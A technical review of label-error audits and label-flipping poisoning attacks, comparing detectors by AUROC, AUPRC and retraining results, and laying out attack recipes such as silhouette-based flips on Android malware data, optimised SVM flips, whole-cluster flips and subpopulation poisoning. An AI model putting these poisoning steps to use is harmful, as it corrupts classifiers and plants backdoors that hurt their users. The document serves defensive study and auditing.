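Automatic relabelling can reduce the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. A defender can make a reduction more likely by changing a label only when the evidence for a particular replacement is strong. Dang and colleagues did this in their text experiments by requiring more than 80% of an example's nearest neighbours to agree on the new label.

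They either deleted or relabelled the 20% most suspicious examples, then retrained BERT. The table shows its test accuracy when they ranked the examples by cosine similarity. "Fixed confusion" means that all the mislabelled examples from a given class have the same wrong label, and "dense groups" is their simulated attack.

| Dataset and errors | No action | Deletion | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
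| Snippets, random | 88.6% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| Snippets, fixed confusion | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Snippets, dense groups | 79.4% | 81.5% | 83.4% |
| IMDB, random | 89.9% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| IMDB, fixed confusion | 89.4% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| IMDB, dense groups | 86.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% |

Deletion helped in all six cases, while relabelling helped in three and did harm in the other three. Deletion is therefore the safer automatic choice here, although relabelling was clearly better for dense groups in Snippets.

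Deletion worked less well with other rankings. For random errors in Snippets, deleting the top 20% of the ranking lowered accuracy for eight of the nine detectors in the study, in one case by almost 15 percentage points. Dang and colleagues suggest that random errors can help a network by discouraging it from fitting the data too closely. But for random errors in IMDB, deletion raised accuracy for all nine detectors, so this can't be a general rule. Snippets is a small dataset, so deleting that much of it may have removed too many correct labels.

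A defender can also keep the suspicious examples but give them less weight in training. For example, a label with a 40% chance of being wrong might count 0.6 times as much as a trusted one. This loses less information than deletion, but it may not stop an attacker. Cutting the weight of 1,500 flipped labels by a third leaves them with roughly the influence of 1,000, and the label-only backdoor by Jha and colleagues worked on 99.4% of triggered images with 1,000 flips. Dey and Islam tested only deletion and suggest lower weights as future work.

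Human review is often practical for ordinary photographs. At ten seconds each, checking 2,981 photographs takes a little over eight hours. Qualified reviewers for medical scans are scarcer and more expensive. If the defender suspects an attack, the reviewers should not be the people who supplied the labels.

### How a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a defender acts only on the top of it. Suppose 1,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and a detector ranks 2,000 correct labels above all the wrong ones and the other 46,500 correct labels below them. The chance that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one is 46,500/48,500, so the AUROC is 0.96, but the first 2,000 examples the defender deletes are all correctly labelled.

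The AUPRC reveals the problem, because it is only about 0.25. When the audit flags the i-th wrong label, it has already flagged 2,000 correct ones, so its precision is i/(2,000 + i). The AUPRC is the average of this precision over all 1,500 wrong labels.

Suppose another detector ranks 1,200 of the wrong labels first and scatters the other 300 at random. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but its AUPRC is about 0.82. The first 2,000 deletions remove about 1,205 wrong labels instead of none.

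### What happened after retraining

Dey and Islam trained a new network on the images that each audit kept. They compared SPECTRE, using a budget of 20% of every class, against the centroid margin with trimmed centres, on frozen features. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
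| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, centroid margin | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, centroid margin | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the same network reaches 92.6% clean accuracy, so the centroid audit recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. It also removed the truck-to-deer backdoor, whose success rate of 0.2% is close to the ordinary error of 0.1%. The audit weakened the dog-to-cat backdoor but did not remove it. Its success rate of 24.3% is about four times the 6.1% that an unpoisoned network produces through ordinary mistakes. Attack success after the audit was also about 24% on two other pairs, cars attacked as trucks and cats attacked as dogs.

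SPECTRE stopped the truck-to-deer attack, as Jha and colleagues had reported. But to catch at least 90% of the flipped labels, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the centroid audit deleted 69. On dogs and cats, SPECTRE did not reach 90% recall even when it deleted half of every class. It also takes longer, because the defender must train a network on the suspect labels before computing any scores. With the final retraining, that makes two full training runs, compared with 1.08 for the audit on frozen features.

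Many of SPECTRE's false positives come from not knowing which class is under attack. When the defender knows that the target is "cat", SPECTRE catches 83% of the flips and flags 1,739 correctly labelled images. The centroid audit performs roughly as well without that information, catching 90% of the flips and flagging 2,082 correctly labelled images.

Confident Learning is the clearest case of an audit with a higher AUROC but a worse result after retraining. On the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.959, against 0.951 for the trimmed centroid margin. Both audits used the same frozen features and made the same number of deletions. But after retraining, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the centroid margin. (The 25.7% differs from the 24.3% in the table by less than the normal variation between runs.) AUPRC ranked the two audits correctly here, at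 0.353 for Confident Learning and 0.727 for the centroid margin.

AUPRC is not a reliable substitute for retraining either. On trucks and deer, Confident Learning had an AUPRC of 0.58 and neighbourhood disagreement had 0.61. Each deleted 2,981 images, yet attack success was 51.3% after one and 8.6% after the other. AUPRC summarises performance across all cut-offs, whereas the defender uses only one. It also counts all flips equally, although some may matter more to the backdoor than others.

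Measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger, so a defender can't do it on a real dataset. They can instead plant their own backdoor in a copy of the data, run the audit with the intended cut-off, retrain, and measure how often the backdoor still works. This tests the audit only against that attack, and an attacker who knows the audit can choose label flips that are harder to remove.

### Injected errors are easier to find than natural ones

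Most tests of label audits start with labels that the researchers believe are right and flip some at random. The researchers then know exactly which labels they flipped, but this method overstates how well detectors find human mistakes, because the randomly flipped labels usually belong to clear, typical images.

Pickler and colleagues measured the difference for detectors that track a network during training. They had each detector flag as many labels as were wrong, then calculated the share of wrong labels it missed. The table gives results for their most consistent method, which averages the network's class probabilities over all of training and compares the given label with the most probable other class.

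| Dataset and source of errors | Labels wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 50% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, majority vote | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, worst of three | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, natural errors | 18.5% | 35.1% |

Because the number of flags equals the number of errors, the share of errors missed equals the share of flags that are false alarms. For the majority-vote labels, there are about 1,050 missed errors and as many false alarms.

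Some of these comparisons are unfair because the error rates differ, and even a random guess misses a smaller share of the errors when more labels are wrong. The fairest comparison is between the "worst of three" labels and the random flips in CIFAR-10, since the images and the type of network are the same. With 40% of labels wrong, the method missed 12.6% of the human errors, roughly twice the share expected from its results on random flips at 20% and 50%. A real audit would probably do worse than any of these figures, because a defender doesn't know the true error rate.

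In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found the same pattern in text. The human errors they added to crowd-labelled datasets were harder to detect than the usual artificial ones. They also had crowd workers verify suspected label errors in IMDB and Amazon reviews. On these real errors, ranking held-out examples by a pretrained language model's loss gave an AUPRC 9 to 36 percentage points higher than earlier models.

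### More realistic artificial errors

Researchers have tried to make injected errors more realistic while still knowing which labels are wrong. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) uses imperfect labelling rules alongside random flips. Chibane and colleagues, who use the same collection of tasks, give the example of a rule that marks any film review containing "pleasant" as positive. Errors from such a rule cluster where it fails, so an audit has to find groups of similar mistakes.

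*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) instead chooses the wrong label according to how often a trained classifier confuses two classes. If T_ab measures how often it mistakes class a for class b, a wrong label for class a becomes b with a probability proportional to exp(T_ab). How realistic this is depends on the scale of T. If there are ten classes, T holds rates between 0 and 1, and the classifier mistakes class a for class b 20% of the time, then b gets about 13% of the wrong labels for class a, barely more than the 11% it would get at random. If T holds raw counts, almost all the wrong labels can go to a single class.

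*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* checks how realistic its artificial labels are by comparing them with CIFAR-10H, a collection in which about 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% a dog, and the artificial process gives 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.2. A small distance shows that the process imitates honest disagreement, but it does not show whether the process imitates deliberate flips, because an attacker need not place those on ambiguous images.

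### When cleaning doesn't help

Finding more errors doesn't always lead to a better classifier. *AQuA* (2023) compared four detectors on images, text, tables and time series in 2,400 experiments. The neighbour vote by Zhu and colleagues was the best at finding injected errors. But the differences between detectors shrank after retraining, and for three of the four, including the neighbour vote, training on the cleaned data was not significantly better than leaving the errors in. *AQuA* attributes this to modern networks tolerating a fair amount of label noise. That tolerance limits the harm from accidental errors, but it doesn't help against a backdoor, which can leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged.

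Cleaning can also make the retrained classifier worse. When the researchers injected no errors, the neighbour vote raised the classifier's F1 score on IMDB reviews from 85 to 90 but lowered it on recordings of whale calls from 68 to 53.

Confident Learning came last in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 without injected errors, it lowered the F1 score from 74 to 46. Flagging far too many labels would probably explain this drop better than a poor ranking alone, because Confident Learning still left a clean accuracy of about 91% in Dey and Islam's test, which fixed the number of deletions. However, the two studies also used different features and training methods.

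### Checks a reviewer should ask for

The most important question about a published audit is whether its cut-off relied on information a defender would not have. Dey and Islam's deletion counts at 90% recall, for example, require the true labels. Chibane and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 90% of the data and used clean validation data to choose the best of 1,440 combinations of settings. Both are reasonable ways to compare detectors, but a defender without trusted labels should expect worse results.

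A reviewer should also ask for the following:

- **Retraining with controls.** The authors should retrain several times on the audited data, and also after deleting the same number of images at random and after deleting exactly the wrong labels. Without the random control, one can't tell how much of SPECTRE's lower clean accuracy comes simply from losing a fifth of the data.
- **Attack success next to the ordinary error rate.** Both should be for the same pair of classes.
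- **Deletions by class.** An average can hide the loss of most of a rare class.
- **A run on data without planted errors.** This shows what the audit costs when there is no attack.
- **Results on natural errors.** Random flips alone overstate how well an audit will find human mistakes.
- **A check of labels the audit did not flag.** Reviewing only flagged labels measures precision but not recall. If people check 500 random unflagged labels out of 47,000 and find 5 wrong, the best estimate is that the audit missed 470 errors, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 1,100.

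## Attacks that flip labels at the edges of clusters

An attacker who can change labels can also use silhouette scores to choose which labels to flip. *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (Taheri, Javidan and colleagues, 2019) describes such an attack on a classifier that separates Android malware from harmless apps. Like activation clustering, the attack computes the silhouette on clusters that k-means finds, not on the given labels.

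### The silhouette-based attack

The classifier sees each app as a list of zeros and ones, where a 1 means that the app has a certain feature, such as permission to send text messages. The attack has three steps:

1. Run k-means with two clusters on the training apps, ignoring their labels.
2. Compute each app's silhouette score with these two clusters as the groups.
3. Flip the label of every app that scores zero or less, from malware to harmless or the reverse.

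The idea is that an app with a negative score could plausibly belong to the other cluster, so changing its label should confuse the classifier. The attacker needs the features of the training apps, but doesn't need to know the classifier or train a model. The computation took between 3 and 210 seconds on a desktop computer. The attack has no flip budget, because the data alone determine how many apps score zero or less.

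### Which apps score below zero

K-means assigns every point to the nearest centre, but a point can still have a negative silhouette score, like the dog that was nearer to the dogs' centre than to the wolves'. Carlson (2016) explained such scores for a related algorithm, which uses a central member of each cluster as its centre, in *How a clustering algorithm in R can end up with negative silhouette*, a reply on a mailing list for users of the statistics software R.

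With squared distances, one can work out exactly where this happens, because a point's mean squared distance to a cluster is d² + V, where d is its distance to the centre and V is the cluster's spread, or variance. Gaido (2023) uses an equivalent formula in *Distributed Silhouette Algorithm* to compute silhouettes without comparing every pair of points. In large clusters, where leaving out the point itself makes little difference, the silhouette is zero or less when

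d²(own) + V(own) ≥ d²(other) + V(other)

K-means ensures that d(own) is no larger than d(other), so the condition can hold only if the point's own cluster has at least as much spread as the other one. The flips therefore all fall in the more spread-out cluster, in a strip along its border with the other cluster. The strip's width is the difference between the two spreads divided by twice the distance between the centres. With spreads of 9 and 1 and centres 10 units apart, the strip is (9 − 1)/(2 × 10) = 0.4 units wide. If both clusters have the same spread, there is no strip and the attack flips almost nothing.

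In this example, k-means splits seven points in a plane into two clusters. The loose cluster contains (0, 6), (0, 0), (0, −6) and (4, 0), and its centre is (1, 0). The tight cluster contains (9, 1), (9, 0) and (9, −1), and its centre is (9, 0). The point (4, 0) is 3 units from its own centre and 5 from the other, so it is in the right cluster. But its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster is 6.14, and its mean distance to the members of the tight cluster is 5.07. Its silhouette is therefore −0.18, while the other six points score above zero. The attack would flip only the label of (4, 0), the point in the loose cluster closest to the tight one.

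Taheri and colleagues use ordinary distances, for which the strip formula is only approximate. *Scalable Distributed Approximation of Internal Measures for Clustering Evaluation*, a 2020 paper on computing such scores for large datasets, points out that squared distances amplify positive and negative scores. With squared distances, the point (4, 0) scores −0.36 instead of −0.18. The same paper describes a simplified silhouette that compares a point's distances to the two centres. On finished k-means clusters this version is never negative, so an attacker who used it would flip only exact ties. All the flips therefore happen because the full silhouette uses average distances to members instead of distances to centres.

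The strip can also cover a whole cluster. Suppose there are 300 features, and each app in a feature-rich cluster has each feature independently with a probability of 20%, compared with 5% in a sparse cluster. Two feature-rich apps then differ in 96 features on average, because they rarely have the same ones, while a feature-rich app and a sparse one differ in only 69. K-means can separate the two groups almost perfectly, but nearly every feature-rich app has a negative silhouette, so the attack would flip its label. This example is extreme because real features depend on each other. However, Taheri and colleagues describe their features as sparse, so an attack meant for the edge of a cluster may reach far into it.

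### The same rule as a repair

Botanists use nearly the same rule to improve classifications. In *Comparison of silhouette-based reallocation methods for vegetation classification*, Lengyel, Roberts and Botta-Dukát (2021) introduce REMOS2, an algorithm that moves every object with a negative silhouette to its nearest other cluster, recomputes the scores and repeats. The attack amounts to one round of REMOS2, except that it changes the labels instead of the clusters.

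If the two clusters match the two classes, the silhouette on found clusters equals the silhouette on given labels. A defender who automatically changes every label with a negative score would then make the same flips as the attacker, even if all the labels had been right. Flipping such a label also reverses the sign of its score, so the false label looks right. In the seven-point example, the score of (4, 0) changes from −0.18 to +0.18.

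The reversal is exact only for a single flip, because flipping many labels at once also changes the groups. Lengyel and colleagues compared REMOS2 with REMOS1, which moves only the worst-placed object in each round. On 55 grassland plots divided into two to five clusters, both algorithms ended with no negative scores. With six, seven or nine clusters, REMOS2 lowered the average silhouette. The attack uses two clusters, and moving many points at once did no harm in this dataset when there were only two. But the attack stops after one round, so it may leave some negative scores.

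The attack doesn't disguise flipped labels if the clusters don't match the classes. K-means might separate large apps with many permissions from small ones, with malware in both groups. Suppose a malicious app on the border between large and small apps has a mean distance of 6 to other malware and 8 to harmless apps. It scores 0.25 with its correct label and −0.25 after the flip, so the flip makes its label more suspicious. Taheri and colleagues don't report how well their clusters matched the labels.

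### Results on Android malware

Taheri and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of Android apps, Drebin, Contagio and Genome. They used three kinds of features: permissions, API calls (requests to the operating system, such as for the phone's location) and intents (messages between parts of apps). For each kind, they trained a small neural network, once with all the features and once with the 300 that a random forest, another type of classifier, ranked as most useful. They used 60% of the apps for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

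The miss rate is the share of malware that the network classifies as harmless. The first two columns give the miss rate after the attack, and the last two give the network's accuracy from a separate comparison in the paper's appendix.

| Dataset and features | Miss rate, all features | Miss rate, 300 features | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, permissions | 10.71% | 11.71% | 87.07% | 75.42% |
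| Drebin, API calls | 16.59% | 12.43% | 98.45% | 83.42% |
| Drebin, intents | 49.21% | 7.94% | 78.38% | 68.86% |
| Contagio, permissions | 6.67% | 23.79% | 97.95% | 71.74% |
| Contagio, API calls | 29.70% | 25.75% | 97.95% | 75.62% |
| Contagio, intents | 45.83% | 3.21% | 96.84% | 86.89% |
| Genome, permissions | 5.95% | 3.46% | 94.57% | 92.65% |
| Genome, API calls | 32.29% | 25.86% | 99.52% | 72.12% |
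| Genome, intents | 45.22% | 0.31% | 99.22% | 94.45% |

When it used all the intents as features, the attacked network missed nearly half the malware in each collection. Taheri and colleagues report that precision and recall for intents fell by about 45%, so most of these misses come from the attack. With only 300 intents, the network missed less than 8%. Selecting features changes the clusters as well as the classifier, so the attack probably flipped different labels in the two settings.

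A network can have a low miss rate and still work badly. In the appendix, the attacked network for Drebin intents raised false alarms on 87% of harmless apps, compared with 86% before the attack. With that many false alarms, a network can reach 78% accuracy only if at least three quarters of the test apps are malware, and it would get most of them right by classifying nearly everything as malware.

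The accuracies in the table probably belong to the tests with 300 features. A network that misses 49% of malware and flags 87% of harmless apps can't be 69% accurate, whatever the mix of apps. The appendix therefore doesn't show how much the attack lowered accuracy in the settings with the highest miss rates.

### The missing flip count

The paper doesn't state how many labels the attack flipped, so a miss rate of 49% could have required flipping 5% of the labels or 40%. It also doesn't state what the same number of random flips would have done, so the damage may have come from the number of flips rather than from using the silhouette to choose them. *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, published in 2023, does give the share of labels flipped. It tests eight malware detectors with 10% and 20% of the training labels flipped.

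The drop in accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many labels the attack flipped. The attack flips the label of every training app in a certain region of the feature space, and test apps should fall in that region about as often as training apps do. A classifier that learns the false labels perfectly will misclassify those test apps, so if it was nearly perfect before the attack, its accuracy will drop by about the share of labels flipped. The drop of 27 percentage points for Genome API calls therefore suggests that the attack flipped roughly a quarter of the labels. For Genome permissions, where accuracy dropped by 2 points, it may have flipped very few.

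The appendix also covers a random forest, a support vector machine, a decision tree and an ordinary neural network. For Genome API calls, all five classifiers lost between 27.0 and 27.4 points, as one might expect if they all learned the same false region. But for Genome permissions, each lost exactly 1.92 points. Exact agreement is surprising for classifiers trained separately, so I would not put much weight on the appendix or estimates derived from it.

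A quarter of the labels is a lot to flip for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Random flips at that rate might do less damage, since the better of two classifiers still has the lower measured error when errors are random. But random flips could still hurt a network that memorises them, so only a test with equal numbers of random flips and flips at cluster edges would show which does more damage.

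### Clusters built by merging

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace k-means with agglomerative hierarchical clustering in *A Label Flipping Attack on Machine Learning Model and Its Defense Mechanism*. This method starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the desired number remains. The attack uses the final clusters to find vulnerable training examples and flips their labels.

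Hierarchical clustering can leave points in the wrong cluster because it never undoes a merge. For example, suppose the points 0, 1, 2, 4.3, 6.3, 9, 9.5 and 10 lie on a line, and the distance between two clusters is the average distance between their members. The three lowest points merge into one cluster, the three highest into another, and 4.3 and 6.3 into a third. The third cluster's distance is 4.3 to the low cluster and 4.2 to the high cluster, so it merges with the high cluster. Point 4.3 now has a mean distance of 4.4 to the other points in its own cluster and 3.3 to those in the low cluster, so its silhouette is −0.25.

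K-means, started from these two clusters, would move 4.3 to the low group, leaving no point with a negative score. An attacker who flips badly placed points would therefore flip one label after hierarchical clustering and none after k-means. Such flips also do not have to be in the more spread-out cluster, because that result depends on every point being nearest to its own centre.

Li, Wang and colleagues report that their attack reduces accuracy more effectively than earlier methods. As with the silhouette-based attack, this result is evidence of a better choice of labels only if each attack flipped the same number of labels.

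### Flips chosen for their damage

Cluster-based attacks guess which labels matter from the positions of the examples. An attacker who knows the classifier can instead estimate the damage directly. The best-studied case is the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible on either side. It gives each training example a loss of

max(0, 1 − y f(x))

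where y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the SVM's output, whose sign is the predicted class. The loss is zero for examples well inside the correct side and grows as they move towards and past the boundary.

In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) look for false labels that have a high loss under the original SVM but a low loss under the SVM trained on them. Fitting these labels makes the retrained SVM fit the true ones less well. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, too many to check, so they alternate between training an SVM on the current flips and choosing the best flips for that SVM. The process usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds and takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

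They compared this method with three simpler ones. The first flips labels at random, the second starts with the examples nearest the SVM's boundary, and the third with those farthest from it. The table shows the share of labels each method had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing, averaged over ten datasets with 200 training examples each. It covers two types of SVM, a linear one with a flat boundary and one that can bend its boundary around the data.

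| Choice of flips | Linear SVM | SVM with a curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by loss | 27% | 11% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |

Flipping labels near the boundary did the least damage by far, less than random flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute this to the SVM's margin, which tolerates some errors close to the boundary. For the linear SVM, flipping the labels of the farthest examples worked about as well as the full optimisation.

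This suggests that attacks at the edges of clusters may be weak. If the clusters match the classes, the edge between them should lie close to the classifier's boundary, where each flip does little. However, the nearest-first method can flip examples on both sides of the boundary, so their effects partly cancel, whereas the silhouette-based attack flips mainly on one side, which pushes the boundary in one direction. The silhouette-based attack may therefore do more damage per flip, but there seems to be no published comparison with equal budgets.

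Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) developed stronger versions in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, which first appeared in a journal in 2015. One version gives priority to examples that the SVM classifies confidently, and picks them from the two classes so that the boundary rotates. Another builds up sets of flips that do more damage together than separately. On one artificial dataset, the second version flipped 20 of 200 labels and raised the test error of an SVM with a curved boundary from 2.5% to 21.75%.

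That is almost two percentage points of error for each percent of labels flipped. A classifier that only learns a false region at the edge of a cluster gains about one point. But Xiao, Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier and the training data, whereas the silhouette-based attack needs only the features and labels.

### Damage and visibility

The most damaging flips also tend to be the easiest to find. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) describe the same trade-off for attackers who add false data points instead of flipping labels.

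The silhouette shows how the conflict arises for label flips. The table again uses two large classes with centres 4 units apart, a standard deviation of 1 and a border halfway between them. It gives an example's silhouette score before and after an attacker flips its label.

| Position of the example | Score with the right label | Score after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units inside the border | 0.17 | −0.17 |
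| 1 unit inside the border | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| At the centre of its class | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 units beyond the centre | 0.66 | −0.66 |

An audit that flags scores below −0.5 would catch all of these flips except the first. The example farthest from the border is slightly harder to find than the one at the centre, because it is an unusual member of its own class. An attacker who wants to do damage would therefore do a little better by flipping labels at the outer edge than at the centre, but both flips are easy to find.

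The attacker can also make only a limited number of flips that are hard to detect. When the class centres are 4 units apart, only about 4% of each class lies close enough to the border, or beyond it, to score above −0.2 after a flip. This share rises to about 21% when the centres are 2 units apart. Better features reduce it by moving the classes apart.

Other scores have the same weakness. Taheri and colleagues observe that relabelling examples by a vote of their neighbours tends to correct flips far from the boundary but has trouble where the classes overlap. Such a vote has even more trouble with a completely flipped strip, because examples inside it have neighbours with the same false label. This problem grows when the attacker flips whole groups.

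Later work has moved from flipping labels at cluster edges towards directly estimating how much damage a flip would do. In *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks*, Rezaei, Taheri and Nowroozi (2026) present an attack that flips high-impact labels while trying to avoid detection. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. On two datasets from internet-connected devices, the attack reduced performance significantly more than conventional attacks did. A label audit at the server could not have caught the flipped labels, because labels never leave the devices.

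## Attacks that flip the labels of whole clusters

An attacker who flips labels at the edge of a class soon runs out of examples close enough to the border to escape notice. The attacker can hide more flipped labels in a class made of several separate clusters. For example, if the attacker relabels every bus in the class "vehicle" as "building", the nearest neighbours of each bus are other buses with the same false label.

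Many classes contain subclasses that form separate clusters. A network trained only on broad classes often separates their unlabelled subclasses in its features, and *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses clustering to recover them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) ran k-means within single classes of medical images. In a collection of chest X-rays, this produced clusters with a high proportion of patients who had a chest drain. Both studies were looking for groups on which a classifier performs poorly, but an attacker can use the same clustering to choose which groups to mislabel.

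### A false label that scores better than the true one

Suppose ten points lie on a line, with class A = {0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13} and class B = {18, 19, 20, 21}. All the labels are correct, but A consists of a main cluster and a distant pair. Point 12 has a mean distance of 8.6 to the rest of A and 7.5 to B, so its silhouette is (7.5 − 8.6)/8.6 = −0.13. If an attacker relabels both 12 and 13 as B, point 12 has a mean distance of 6.2 to the rest of its new class and 10.5 to A, so its silhouette rises to (10.5 − 6.2)/10.5 = 0.41.

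The other scores also favour the false labels or can't tell the difference. Only the silhouette is better when it is higher.

| Score | Point 12, true label | Point 12, false label | Point 13, true label | Point 13, false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | −0.13 | 0.41 | −0.31 | 0.53 |
| Disagreement, nearest neighbour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagreement, two neighbours | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
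| Centroid margin | −0.7 | −5.3 | 1.3 | −7.3 |
| IC-av | 54.2 | 16.8 | 54.2 | 16.8 |

The average silhouette of all ten points rises from 0.59 to 0.77, so a defender comparing the two sets of labels would prefer the false one.

Flipping both points hides the attack much better than flipping one. If the attacker relabels only point 12, its score is just 0.13, and its nearest neighbour has a different label. Point 13, which still has its correct label, then looks far worse, with a score of −0.53.

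### When an audit would still notice

The silhouette can detect the flip if the small cluster lies much nearer to the rest of its true class than to the class the attacker assigned it. If the pair were at 6 and 7 instead of 12 and 13, the flipped points would score −0.59 and −0.46.

How much nearer it must be depends on the cluster's size. Suppose there are two large classes, and the members of a cluster lie at a mean distance w from each other, D from the rest of their true class and E from the other class. After the flip, the cluster makes up a share s of its new class, so

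a ≈ sw + (1 − s)E and b = D

Consider a flipped cluster whose points are, on average, w = 1 from each other, D = 6 from their true class and E = 10 from the other points in their new class. If the cluster makes up 10% of the new class, it scores −0.34, which is suspicious. If it makes up half, it scores +0.08, although it is still much closer to its true class than to the rest of the new one. The score rises because the cluster's points lower each other's average distance to the new class.

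Neighbourhood disagreement works if the attacker flips only a minority of the cluster's labels. If the attacker flips a random 60% of the labels in a large cluster, a flipped example disagrees with only about 40% of its neighbours, while a correctly labelled one disagrees with about 60%. A cut-off of one half therefore mostly flags correct labels, and relabelling by a vote of the neighbours would change most of them to the false label.

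A small flipped cluster can pass this test. With the 20 neighbours and the cut-off of one half that Dey and Islam used, 11 flipped examples are enough if they are all among each other's nearest neighbours. Each then shares its false label with ten of its 20 neighbours, so the audit flags none of them.

Honest annotators can produce the same pattern. Larson and Leach found label errors in scanned documents that recurred in the same direction, because nobody had specified where one category ended and the next began. They therefore estimated the error rate by human review instead of with an automatic detector.

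### Subpopulation poisoning

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed an attack that damages a classifier on one group and leaves it mostly intact elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data, only a separate sample from the same source. The version based on clusters has four steps:

1. Train a network on the attacker's own sample.
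2. Take the features from its last hidden layer and divide the sample into 100 clusters with k-means.
3. Choose a cluster and draw examples from it.
4. Give these examples a single wrong label and add them to the victim's training set.

This attack adds falsely labelled examples instead of flipping existing labels. Its strength is the number of added examples divided by the number of training examples in the target group. A strength of 1 produces the same share of false labels in the group as flipping half of its labels, and a strength of 2 produces the same share as flipping two thirds.

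The researchers tested small and large networks on CIFAR-10, UTKFace (faces labelled by gender), IMDB reviews and UCI Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose in the five most damaged clusters, on test examples the attacker had never seen. The last column gives the rise outside the target cluster.

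| Dataset and network | In the cluster, strength 1 | In the cluster, strength 2 | Elsewhere, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

These clusters had about 40 to 180 examples on average, so the attacker needed few false labels. But the results describe the worst cases. An attacker can't be sure beforehand which five clusters will have the largest rise in error, and choosing them after the test also favours clusters where the error rose partly by chance.

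The attacker can also choose a group by recorded traits such as race, gender and education. On UCI Adult, an attack of strength 2 on Black women whose education ended with high school lowered the classifier's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%. Clusters were usually easier to damage than groups defined by traits. For the five worst groups on UCI Adult, attacks of strength 2 caused average damage of 36.7 points with clusters and 19.5 points with traits.

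Features that describe the images well help the attacker as much as the auditor. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, an attack at strength 1 did 18.7 points of damage using clusters of raw pixels and 32.7 using clusters of last-layer features. The features also have to resemble those of the victim network. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the damage fell from 61.6 points to 15.7 when the clusters came from a different kind of network.

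Such attacks are hard to detect from overall accuracy, because misclassifying a group that makes up 3% of the test data can't lower accuracy by more than three points. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) demonstrates this on a classifier of vehicle sounds. Changing 48 training labels, or 0.5%, made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attacker had flipped only about a sixth of their labels, which suggests that an attack on a rare class may not need to flip a majority of its labels.

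### Defences that failed

Jagielski and colleagues first tried two defences designed for attacks on overall accuracy. TRIM trains a model, drops the examples with the highest loss and repeats. SEVER does the same with a score based on gradients. The researchers gave both methods the exact number of false examples, which a real defender wouldn't know. The table shows the damage to four clusters of faces at strength 2, in percentage points.

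| Cluster | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM rescued the first cluster completely but made the fourth slightly worse. An artificial example shows how that can happen. It has three groups of 20 points, with 30 falsely labelled points added to one group. The model learned the false label in that group, so the correctly labelled points had the higher loss, and TRIM removed them instead of the falsely labelled ones.

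Two backdoor defences also did badly. On the faces, activation clustering found every false example but removed 25.7% of the training set, and the damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures, which flags examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in a network's features, removed 15% of the IMDB reviews but found only 13.3% of the false ones, about as many as deleting reviews at random would have found.

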